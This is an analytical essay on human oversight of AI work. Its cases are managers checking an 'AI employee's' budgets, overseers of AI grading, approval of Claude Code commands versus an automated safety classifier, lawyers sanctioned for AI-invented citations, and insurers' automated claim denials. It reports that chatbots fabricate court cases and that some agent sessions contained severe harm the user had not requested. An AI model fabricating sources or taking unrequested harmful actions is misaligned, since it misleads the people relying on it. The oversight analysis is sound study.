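But organisations that list agents on their organisation charts also tended to be larger, and their respondents less senior. Thirty-one percent had more than 10,000 staff, compared with 17 percent of the others, and 43 percent of their respondents ranked below director, compared with 30 percent elsewhere. Wiles and colleagues looked for the same pattern among daily users of AI, people in technology companies and people in large firms, and did not find it. They do not report testing seniority in this way. Listing agents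 on the chart may make the label believable, or it may reflect some other difference between these managers and the rest.

### More than a name

The stories differed in more than the words "tool" and "employee". Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently" started using the tool and had drafted the budgets with it themselves. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had written the drafts, had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart. Six months on the team suggests that ALEX-3's work has been acceptable, which could make managers complacent. Managers may also read their own drafts more carefully than somebody else's.

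In the human version of the story, Alex had also joined six months earlier and written the drafts, yet managers in the subgroup did not become less accurate when they checked Alex's work. So neither the six months nor the change of author seems enough to explain the drop. They could still matter when the drafter is a machine, since six months of good work may reassure people more about software than about a recent hire. A cleaner experiment would give the tool and the AI employee the same six-month history and change only the label.

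Some managers missed or forgot the label. Afterwards, about 24 percent of the tool group and about 11 percent of the AI employee group could not correctly identify who or what had drafted the documents. This would tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups.

Wiles attributes the result to what people consider their own work. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she says that people who make an error in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe Steve made the error. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that one manager Wiles interviewed described this happening with an agent named Kevin. When something went wrong, colleagues asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

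### From 16 percent to 18 percent

Press reports often say that accuracy fell by 18 percent, but Wiles and colleagues put the drop at 16 percent. Their figure is the fall in F1 as a share of the tool group's score (0.069 ÷ 0.44). F1 depends on false alarms as well as on recall, the share of errors that managers found. Recall alone fell by 19 percent (0.071 ÷ 0.37).

The 18 percent comes from BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* and *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), which both report that managers found 18 percent fewer errors but don't explain the calculation. The number matches neither the fall in F1 nor the fall in recall in the March draft of the paper, so it may come from a different version of the analysis. HCAMag reported about 16 percent from a July version with a new subtitle, and Heil reported 17 percent in November from a version with a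 third subtitle. The other main results Heil lists are the same as in March.

The difference between these percentages matters little with a margin of error this wide. A bigger problem is that BCG's summaries apply the figure to managers in general, when it describes only those with AI agents on their organisation charts. Rogelberg's article in Fortune does the same, and adds that managers in the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, summarising their own article for Harvard Business Review, likewise list damage to trust and professional identity among the experiment's findings. In the March draft, the evidence on trust and identity comes from the survey, which found a correlation between leaders presenting AI as a teammate and managers reporting less trust. The experiment found no significant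 effect on worries about job security.

### Who answers for an AI employee?

The managers who shifted responsibility to ALEX-3 were giving it to something that can't be fired, fined or sued. Wiles and colleagues call this an "accountability wedge", a gap between whoever seems responsible and whoever can bear the consequences. If other people don't share the managers' view, the managers may be surprised to be blamed when something goes wrong.

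*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* warns employers that pairing someone with an AI can make that person seem mainly responsible, even when this is unwarranted. A manager could therefore feel less responsible for an AI employee's work while colleagues and customers hold the manager more responsible for it. No study has yet measured both judgments for the same mistake.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much responsibility people assign themselves because they made different comparisons. Participants in the AIHR study took more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues' main result compares an AI employee with an AI tool. When Wiles and colleagues compared the AI employee with the human employee, managers without agents on their charts assigned themselves about 4 points more responsibility in the AI version. That fits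 the AIHR result, although the difference was not significant.

Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like staff, arguing that defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation help leaders decide what to leave to machines and make employees more willing to use them. The experiment does not support the last point, because calling the AI an employee did not make managers more willing to adopt it. Fuller and Wiles hold similar views on accountability, however. Fuller wants humans to remain responsible for oversight and risk, and Wiles told HCAMag that "every agent is owned by a person" who should answer for its mistakes. A company could follow both pieces of advice by giving the agent a defined job and listing its owner beside it on the organization chart.

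### Overseers who started grading

Managers who review an AI employee's work may check too little of it. People newly titled "overseer" can make the opposite mistake and redo all the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students, half in computer science and half in psychology. The researchers asked each participant to oversee an AI that had graded the answers to two exam exercises. They explained that university rules required a human to check that the marks were valid.

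Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each, so they could not finish. One said she knew she was supposed to oversee the AI, but the layout of the answers had made her fall back into old grading habits. Participants described feeling frustrated, bored or useless, and some felt the AI had given them extra work.

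The participants' behaviour was reasonable. Someone asked to check a mark will naturally work out what it should be, and with enough time this would be the most thorough method. But the title "overseer" and the time limit called for checking only a sample, while the materials looked exactly like a pile of marking. Neither the title nor the explanation indicated which answers to check.

After some reflection, the participants came up with better plans. Some proposed focusing on unusual answers and on papers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worst. Another plan was to look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed. A participant who did this found the task more satisfying than the others did, because a correction could make a difference to a student.

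The groups then designed screens for the overseer. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test and kept only one for finishing the whole task. An overseer who has to press "accept" 82 times will feel obliged to judge 82 answers. If the only button for individual marks is "change grade", the overseer can leave most marks alone and investigate a few. But every mark the overseer never looks at then goes through by default, so the overseer moves from being in the loop to being on the loop. The university would need to be content with that before removing the accept/reject button.

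Several participants also wanted the AI to seem more like a colleague they could discuss a grade and share responsibility with. One group gave it a human-like name and appearance, and another made it a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues note that a more human-like AI could make overseers feel more connected to it but also more biased. In the ALEX-3 experiment, some managers who thought of an AI as a colleague did share responsibility with it and checked its work less accurately, which is another reason for caution.

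The workshops had no comparison group and did not measure how many grading errors people caught, so they can't show which screen works best. But they show that people can understand a new role and keep doing the old task, especially when everything on the desk still looks the same.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Programmers have had to approve an AI's work far more often than managers have. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes software by running a long series of commands. Under manual approval, it stops before many of them and waits for the user's permission, sometimes hundreds of times a day, which keeps the user in the loop.

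According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans an agent presents. The people and their title are the same in both cases, but the task is different. Programmers review a plan once and give their opinion on something they care about, whereas a permission request interrupts their work for a decision about one line.

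A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and should be approved. People also reject plans because of taste rather than danger. A test of whether approvers notice danger has to include a command they should refuse.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, Anthropic changed the text of a permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. An automated classifier, a program that judges whether a command is safe, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

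A human approver would have added very little to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If the testers and the classifier had made their errors independently, the testers should have caught about 16, so their errors evidently overlapped. The testers also missed most of the commands that the classifier caught.

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like the decline that Mackworth found in radar observers, and the cause may be similar, since users who see one harmless request after another come to expect that the next will probably be harmless too. Some of the decline could also come from differences between people, because the testers who reach 50 requests may be those who approve things quickly.

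Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval in its own product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and a programmer might read a command more carefully when it could delete their own work. But human approval would have to improve a great deal from a catch rate of 13.6 percent to match the classifier.

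### From approving to checking in

Many users had already stopped approving each step, though their title had not changed. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

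In August Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers, under the name "auto mode". The agent now goes ahead with any action the classifier doesn't block, so the user has moved from in the loop to on the loop. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He makes an exception for work that touches other teams. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he goes back to approving its comments himself, perhaps because they will appear under his name. He seems to decide where to pay attention based on who will be affected, which is a more useful guide than requiring approval for every command.

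Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, those in auto mode were also less likely to contain severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for (2.4 percent, compared with 6.3 percent of those with manual approval). This comparison is weaker than the one with the testers because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs, and because an AI model graded the harm.

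Auto mode mostly postpones human approval. At Nuro, which Anthropic names as a customer, agents work overnight and have pull requests ready for engineers to review in the morning. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which someone normally reads before they become part of the product. Reviewing a whole change is more like judging a plan than clicking through commands, so engineers may well engage with it more. But a change can be long, and business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 percent more pull requests, which their colleagues have to review unless agents do it.

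Better agents could make this reading harder to keep up. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI grows more reliable, people become harder and more expensive to motivate as overseers. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one pull request out of a thousand, an engineer who approves everything unread will look as good as a careful one for months, and will get through more work. Paying engineers by results would then usually reward the careless one.

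An employer could test whether approvers read what they approve by planting errors, as Wiles and colleagues did in budgets and Anthropic did in permission requests, and seeing who finds them. This can't be judged from an approver's title or number of approvals. Planting errors would also make them more common, and reviewers who expect to find errors have more reason to look.

Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Someone who sees three such requests a day might do much better than a tester reviewing their fiftieth, but even the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session usually approved it.

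## Lawyers who sign filings written with AI

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies to the judge that they have checked it. Signing it unread therefore breaks a legal rule, which is usually not true of a programmer who approves an agent's command unread. Other professionals, including physicians who work for insurers, also sign off on work that software helped to produce, but the meaning of a lawyer's signature is unusually explicit.

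Invented court decisions in a filing make it easy to see whether the lawyer who signed it checked the citations. Chatbots asked for cases that support an argument sometimes make them up, complete with names and reference numbers. Judges call these hallucinations. Anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, whereas a missed brain bleed leaves room to argue about what a careful radiologist would have seen.

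### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one attorney to sign every written motion. A lawyer who signs or files a document, or later relies on it in court, certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. The lawyer must have reached that view after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

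Careless signers are at fault because they have a duty to inquire. A lawyer who sincerely believed that an invented case was real has not lied, but that belief is no defence if the lawyer never checked. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), Justice O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court that a signature certifies that the signer has read the document and made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Judges therefore ask what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, and they don't need to find bad faith.

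The signer's duty is the same no matter who wrote the text. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that this duty is "nondelegable", so a signer can hand the research to a colleague but is still responsible for the result. The same decision shielded law firms from penalties under the rule, but a 1993 amendment reversed that part. A firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

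Lawyers who sign filings have more control than most of the people Elish called moral crumple zones. They may not have chosen the software or written the argument, but they can look up the cited cases and can refuse to sign.

### Wadsworth v. Walmart

In January 2025, lawyers for a family suing Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes over a fire asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming to exclude certain evidence from trial. Their motions cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. The court's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) describes what each of the three lawyers who signed the motions had done.

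Rudwin Ayala wrote the motions, uploaded them to an AI tool run by his firm, Morgan & Morgan, and asked it to add case law. He had never used AI this way before, and he did not check the cases it supplied. His supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, had told him to write the motions and suggested one term to exclude. Taly Goody was local counsel, a lawyer licensed in Wyoming who had sponsored the other two so they could appear there for this case. She did not help draft the motions. Neither Morgan nor Goody seems to have received a copy before Ayala filed the motions, but all three lawyers' electronic signatures were on them.

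Judge Kelly Rankin found that all three had violated Rule 11. Morgan and Goody had relied on Ayala's experience. Rankin considered this understandable in Morgan's case, but making no inquiry at all could not be reasonable. Even a quick read might have raised suspicion, because the invented citations had no page references and gave only a year where lawyers normally give a full date. Rankin wrote that it might have been "a closer call" if either of them had made some inquiry.

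Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, mainly because Ayala was the drafter. Rankin fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each for the same omission, although one was the drafter's supervisor and the other a local sponsor with no previous cases in that court. Their signatures seem to have mattered more than their different roles.

Three people certified the motions by signing them, but this did not make them very vigilant. On January 29 the defendants told the court in writing that AI might have generated the citations. The lawyers apparently did not discover the problem until February 6, when the judge ordered them to explain themselves. Nobody on the team seems to have looked up the cases in those eight days.

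Rankin did not pursue the law firms. Morgan & Morgan had evidence that it had trained staff not to use the tool the way Ayala did. After the judge ordered an explanation, the firm also added an on-screen acknowledgement that users must verify the tool's output.

### Johnson v. Dunn

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, concerns five false citations in two motions by lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm defending the former head of Alabama's prison system. The lawyers in Wyoming had left the citations to one person, but at Butler Snow three lawyers handled the drafts and each assumed that someone else's work was sound.

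William Cranford drafted the motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two points and inserted the results without checking them. Cranford proofread the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court he did not typically check citations his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read one of the two motions and briefly scanned the other, approving it within about 15 minutes. He said the group expected whoever added a citation to make sure it was accurate.

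Cranford checked the text, but for the wrong kind of error. His position also resembled that of the first officers who hesitated to challenge a captain, although he described a habit of trusting his supervisors rather than a fear of questioning them.

Rule 11 did not apply, because since 1993 it has excluded motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Judge Anna Manasco instead used the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. She found that all three lawyers met this higher standard. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings and his firm's policy. Cranford could have exposed the false citations with a spot check. Lunsford was responsible for the team but neither verified its citations nor required anyone else to.

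Reeves asked Manasco not to punish his colleagues for his error. She publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to every lawyer in their firm, and to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. Small fines had become the usual penalty for invented citations, and she thought they were not deterring anyone.

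| Lawyer and role | Part in the motions | Knew AI had supplied the cases? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Wadsworth*** | | | |
| Ayala, drafter | Added the cases and signed | Yes | $3,000 fine and removal from the case |
| Morgan, supervisor | Signature on motions he had not read | No | $1,000 fine |
| Goody, local counsel | Signature on motions she had not read | No | $1,000 fine |
| ***Johnson*** | | | |
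| Reeves, partner | Added the cases | Yes | Reprimand, removal and referral to the bar |
| Cranford, drafter | Proofread, signed and filed | No | Same as Reeves |
| Lunsford, group leader | Read neither closely but allowed use of his name | No | Same as Reeves |
| Chism, associate | Name on one motion he had not read | No | Released |
| Potter, attorney | Name on one motion by mistake | No | Released |

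Lunsford and Daniel Chism were both named on the first motion, and neither had read it. Manasco released Chism because he supervised nobody and nothing indicated that he had let anyone use his signature. Lunsford had authorised the use of his name, and his seniority counted against him because it gave him the power to make his team check its work.

Manasco also released the firm. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about invented material in June 2023, required written permission to use chatbots for research, and set up an AI committee. After the false citations were discovered, it paid another firm to examine its lawyers' earlier work. A team of 28 attorneys checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated ones.

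The firm had no specific policy, though, on whose names should appear on a filing, and it told the court it needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign even when it comes from a senior colleague. Rule 11 would normally have made the firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but to sanction it under the court's inherent power, Manasco needed evidence that the firm itself had acted in bad faith, and she found none.

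### Ayinde and the duties of leaders

English judges have paid more attention to who runs the office. The High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) dealt with two cases together. The judges relied on lawyers' professional duties to the court, and the rulings involve no direct equivalent of Rule 11's certification.

Frederick Ayinde was seeking housing from a London council. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still completing her training, cited five cases that did not exist. The solicitor at Haringey Law Centre, the charity that instructed her, did not routinely check citations supplied by barristers. When the council's lawyer questioned the cases, the law centre dismissed the concerns without investigating.

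At an earlier hearing, Mr Justice Ritchie had ordered Forey and the law centre to pay wasted costs, which compensate an opponent for a lawyer's misconduct. He held the whole legal team, including the solicitors, responsible for the document's accuracy, according to Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court*.

Forey denied using AI. According to Lloyd's *Prompting Misconduct* (2025), the High Court thought she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and then lied about it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court. The judges still chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was junior and questions about her supervision remained unanswered (Legal IT Insider, *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI*, 2025). They referred her to the barristers' regulator and asked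 it to examine the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her work. They also referred the law centre's solicitor to his regulator, though they had no reason to think he had meant to mislead anyone.

In the other case the false citations came from the client. Hamad Al-Haroun had researched the law himself, using AI among other sources, and his solicitor, Mr Hussain, submitted the results to the court without checking them. The judges found it "extraordinary" that a lawyer would rely on his client for legal research. They accepted that Al-Haroun had not intended to mislead them, and referred Hussain and his firm to the solicitors' regulator.

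Like Rankin, the judges held that lawyers must check research they receive from others. Edge (2025) quotes their comparison with a lawyer who relies on a trainee. But the judges also addressed people who had worked on neither case. Heads of chambers and managing partners must now take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone who provides legal services understands and follows their duties when using AI. In similar future cases, the court may ask whether they have done so.

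That warning gives leaders a reason to act before anyone in their office makes a mistake, but courts may still start with the individual. When non-existent cases appeared in a Birmingham claim later in 2025, a judge ordered the solicitor to explain in a witness statement how it had happened, and the court then considered whether to act against him (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University*, 2025).

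### Supervisors and local counsel in later rulings

A Delaware ruling from November 2026 treated local counsel more leniently than Goody. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing invented authorities, but sanctioned only two of them, at $3,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that the third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for its errors. The late arrival is a questionable excuse, however, because a lawyer who has no time to check a brief can decline to sign it.

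Firms can also shift the consequences onto junior lawyers. In December 2025, a lawyer named Anderson responded to an order about false citations in a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. She admitted wrongful reliance and fired her firm's junior attorney. Under the signature rule, a senior lawyer can't avoid responsibility to the court by blaming a subordinate, but the firm can still punish the subordinate more severely.

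Some penalties are now much heavier than those in Wyoming. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who found his AI-generated citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case.

### Has the rule made lawyers check?

In 2023, after lawyers in a New York case had filed citations to cases invented by ChatGPT, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, hoped the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

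The main count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist. It had 129 cases around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By October 10, 2026, the total had grown about seventeenfold to 2,184, with 1,492 of those cases in the United States (Vaquill, 2026).

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers people who represented themselves as well as lawyers. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes that the list is incomplete because it depends partly on people sending in examples.

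Even a complete list of rulings could not settle whether signers have become more careful. The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share of drafts with an invented citation × share of those that the signer misses × share of the missed ones that reach the database

Suppose lawyers draft 100,000 filings with AI in one year. The AI invents a citation in 10 percent of them, signers miss 20 percent of those, and 5 percent of the missed ones end up in the database. That gives 100 recorded cases. A few years later, lawyers draft a million filings with AI, and the AI invents citations just as often. Signers now miss only 10 percent, but judges and opponents have learned what to look for, so 10 percent of the missed ones reach the database. The count rises to 1,000, even though signers miss invented citations half as often as before.

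These numbers are made up because nobody has reliable figures for most of the terms. The software's error rate is the best studied. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found rates of 17 to 33 percent for specialised legal research tools. Newer tools may do better. Detection is inconsistent even in court. In the Pennsylvania case, the judge had already noticed readily apparent false citations or quotations, while the opposing side's response flagged only one invented quotation.

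The same difficulty weakens Manasco's argument that the number of cases proves fines don't deter. Charlotin's database doesn't include invented citations that lawyers catch before filing, so fines might have prevented many more cases. The count does show that some lawyers still don't check their filings, despite years of publicity and penalties.

Evidence about individual lawyers' habits is mostly discouraging, but it comes from lawyers whom courts caught. Cranford, Lunsford and the solicitor in *Ayinde* all said they routinely trusted colleagues' citations. In a federal case covered by NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026), a lawyer admitted that she had not independently verified her citations. Her opponent had pointed out false ones, but her "corrected" filing still contained some of them.

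The audit of Butler Snow's filings is more reassuring, since it covered work that nobody had alleged was false. But the lawyers said they had not used public chatbots to find citations for any other filing. If that is true, the audit is little evidence of how well they check citations that come from AI.

To get a better answer, a court could check a random sample of filings each year and ask the signers, in confidence, whether they had used AI. The share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations would show whether the problem was getting worse, though improvements in the software would still complicate any conclusion about the signers. The sample could also show whether filings with three signatures are more accurate than filings with one, which *Wadsworth* gives reason to doubt.

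### The signer and the office

The best argument for holding every signer responsible is that otherwise a team can arrange its work so that nobody is responsible. Each of the three Butler Snow lawyers could blame a colleague, and Manasco observed that no attorney had made sure the motions were free of false statements. Under a strict rule, judges also don't have to reconstruct who typed what. Signers can comply with it, since looking up a handful of cases takes far less effort than supervising a car for hours.

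Research on accountability by Skitka and others gives some support to Rule 11's approach, because lawyers know before they sign that they must answer for accuracy. Its weakness may be that a busy lawyer signs many filings and rarely has to explain one, so the duty is easy to forget until a judge asks about a filing.

Critics can reply that punishing signers leaves the office's workflow unchanged. In *When AI Policies Fail*, an analysis of *Johnson*, the retired judge Artigliere (2025) stresses that the case did not involve a struggling solo practitioner. Butler Snow had received more than $40 million from its client since 2020 and had written policies on AI, but its filings still contained false citations. Both American courts gave the firms credit for their existing warnings or training. A firm could conclude that it is safest to issue a policy, collect acknowledgements and leave its workflow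 alone, much as Uber banned phones but seldom checked the videos of its operators.

Morgan & Morgan's extra acknowledgement is open to this criticism. Ayala had already certified by signature that he had made a reasonable inquiry, and a second reminder would be just as easy to click through. Butler Snow responded more substantially, promising a protocol requiring someone to confirm before filing that every cited authority exists, is accurate and is relevant.

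That change followed the threat of sanctions against individual lawyers, so holding signers strictly responsible can lead a firm to fix its workflow, at least after a public embarrassment. For the new check to cover every citation, somebody has to look up the cases after the last edit, when there is usually the least time left before the deadline. Reeves added his citations after Cranford had finished the first draft, so a check of that draft would have missed them.

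## Physicians who sign insurers' automated denials

American health insurers employ doctors called medical directors to decide claims from patients they never meet. Many states require a physician to review a claim before an insurer rejects it as not medically necessary. In California, for example, only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse care on those grounds. The rule does not cover refusals for other reasons, such as an invalid billing code.

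State regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, consult the insurer's coverage policy and use their own expertise. A patient who sees a doctor's signature on a denial letter might assume the doctor did all this. Lawsuits against two of the largest insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, allege that software made the decisions instead.

### Fifty claims at a time

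Doctors bill Cigna with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis is on the company's list of acceptable reasons for that procedure. More than 200 diagnoses justify a vitamin D test, for instance. If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, who can approve the denial.

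PxDx is a rule-based matching program that does not learn from data or predict anything about a patient. Cigna (2023) correctly said that it was not artificial intelligence. Cigna also said that it was not an algorithm, but programmers would call any step-by-step procedure of this kind an algorithm. The more important dispute is over what the medical director does after the software finds a mismatch.

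In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna records, that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that medical directors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

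At 1.2 seconds per case, a reviewer could sign 3,000 denials an hour. The table compares that pace with the former doctor's estimate and with two slower paces.

| Time per case | Cases per hour | Hours needed for 300,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (the former doctor's estimate) | 18,000 | 17 |
| 1.2 seconds (the reported average) | 3,000 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 2,500 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 10,000 |

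Reviewing the 300,000 cases at two minutes each would have kept about 30 doctors busy full-time for two months. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds each, the reviews took 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken about 40 hours at that pace.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It later said on its website that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it reviewed claims after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, and that most patients whose claims it denied owed nothing extra. According to Cigna, the software automatically approved 94 percent of the claims it checked. This figure is consistent with ProPublica's, since 300,000 denials would be 6 percent of five million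 claims, but it does not show how carefully anyone read the claims in that 6 percent.

The two accounts also agree on the size of a batch. Cigna said unmatched claims went to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time, as Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by lawyers for both sides, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", without naming the patient's medical records.

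### Why review each claim at all?

Cigna's best argument is that a doctor has little to add when the policy is clear. If Cigna covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the bill lists a different one, reading the file may not change the answer. Cigna also says that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, refuses mismatched claims without offering a conversation with a doctor. ProPublica reports, however, that Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject them on medical grounds. The physician may therefore be involved mainly because of how Cigna classifies the refusal.

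The case of Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, shows what the codes can miss. His doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by Dopke. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, although the test was what revealed it. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Reading the file might have prevented the first refusal, but the second doctor cited his records and still reached the wrong answer.

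Careful review is also expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that having a nurse and then a medical director check a claim before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that the change would lead it to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. On those figures, an ordinary review would have cost more than the refusal saved. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, said that manual review would add administrative expense and require many more medical directors.

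Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A count of cases gives a doctor no reason to expect questions about accuracy. Patients were also unlikely to expose many errors, since Cigna expected only 5 percent of them to appeal. Cigna says that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims and that savings go to its clients, mainly employers.

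### The case against Cigna

Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, but the members alleged that PxDx had decided instead. Cigna replied that its doctors used the system, so a medical director had made each decision.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

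At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so neither statement is a finding that Cigna's doctors behaved this way. Drozd provisionally decided what Cigna's promise meant, without deciding whether Cigna had broken it.

One part of the ruling did rest on evidence, a Cigna medical officer's sworn statement that patients always received a distinctive letter after a PxDx denial and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. The plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict this, so Drozd found that PxDx had not handled those three patients' claims and dismissed their challenges to PxDx.

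He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He gave them a chance to fix this, but they chose not to. The remaining claims allege that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and broke California's unfair competition law. A denial can therefore be correct under the policy and still be unlawful if the wrong person, or no person, made it.

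Cigna (2025) then filed an answer denying that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admitting it had used the "PxDx claim review process" to determine whether services were medically necessary. Cigna counts the medical director's sign-off as part of that process, so it did not admit that software alone made those determinations.

By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court had already set a trial for November 30, 2027. A similar suit against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

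### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The tool in the UnitedHealth case, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury by comparing them with similar patients. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed it. The plaintiffs are members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, or the estates of members who have died.

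Patients insured by UnitedHealth allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians and overrode their doctors' recommendations. They also say employees had to follow the tool's rigid criteria or risk being fired. If so, UnitedHealth's reviewers had less freedom than the Cigna doctors in ProPublica's account, who may have been able to refuse to sign a denial but had little time or information to make the decision.

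UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The company's public statements have been narrower, describing the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need and not as the basis for coverage decisions.

The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth must have known the tool was inaccurate because patients who appealed won more than 90 percent of the time. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure, even if it is right, may overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. A high reversal rate would still be a reason for the company to check the denials that nobody appealed.

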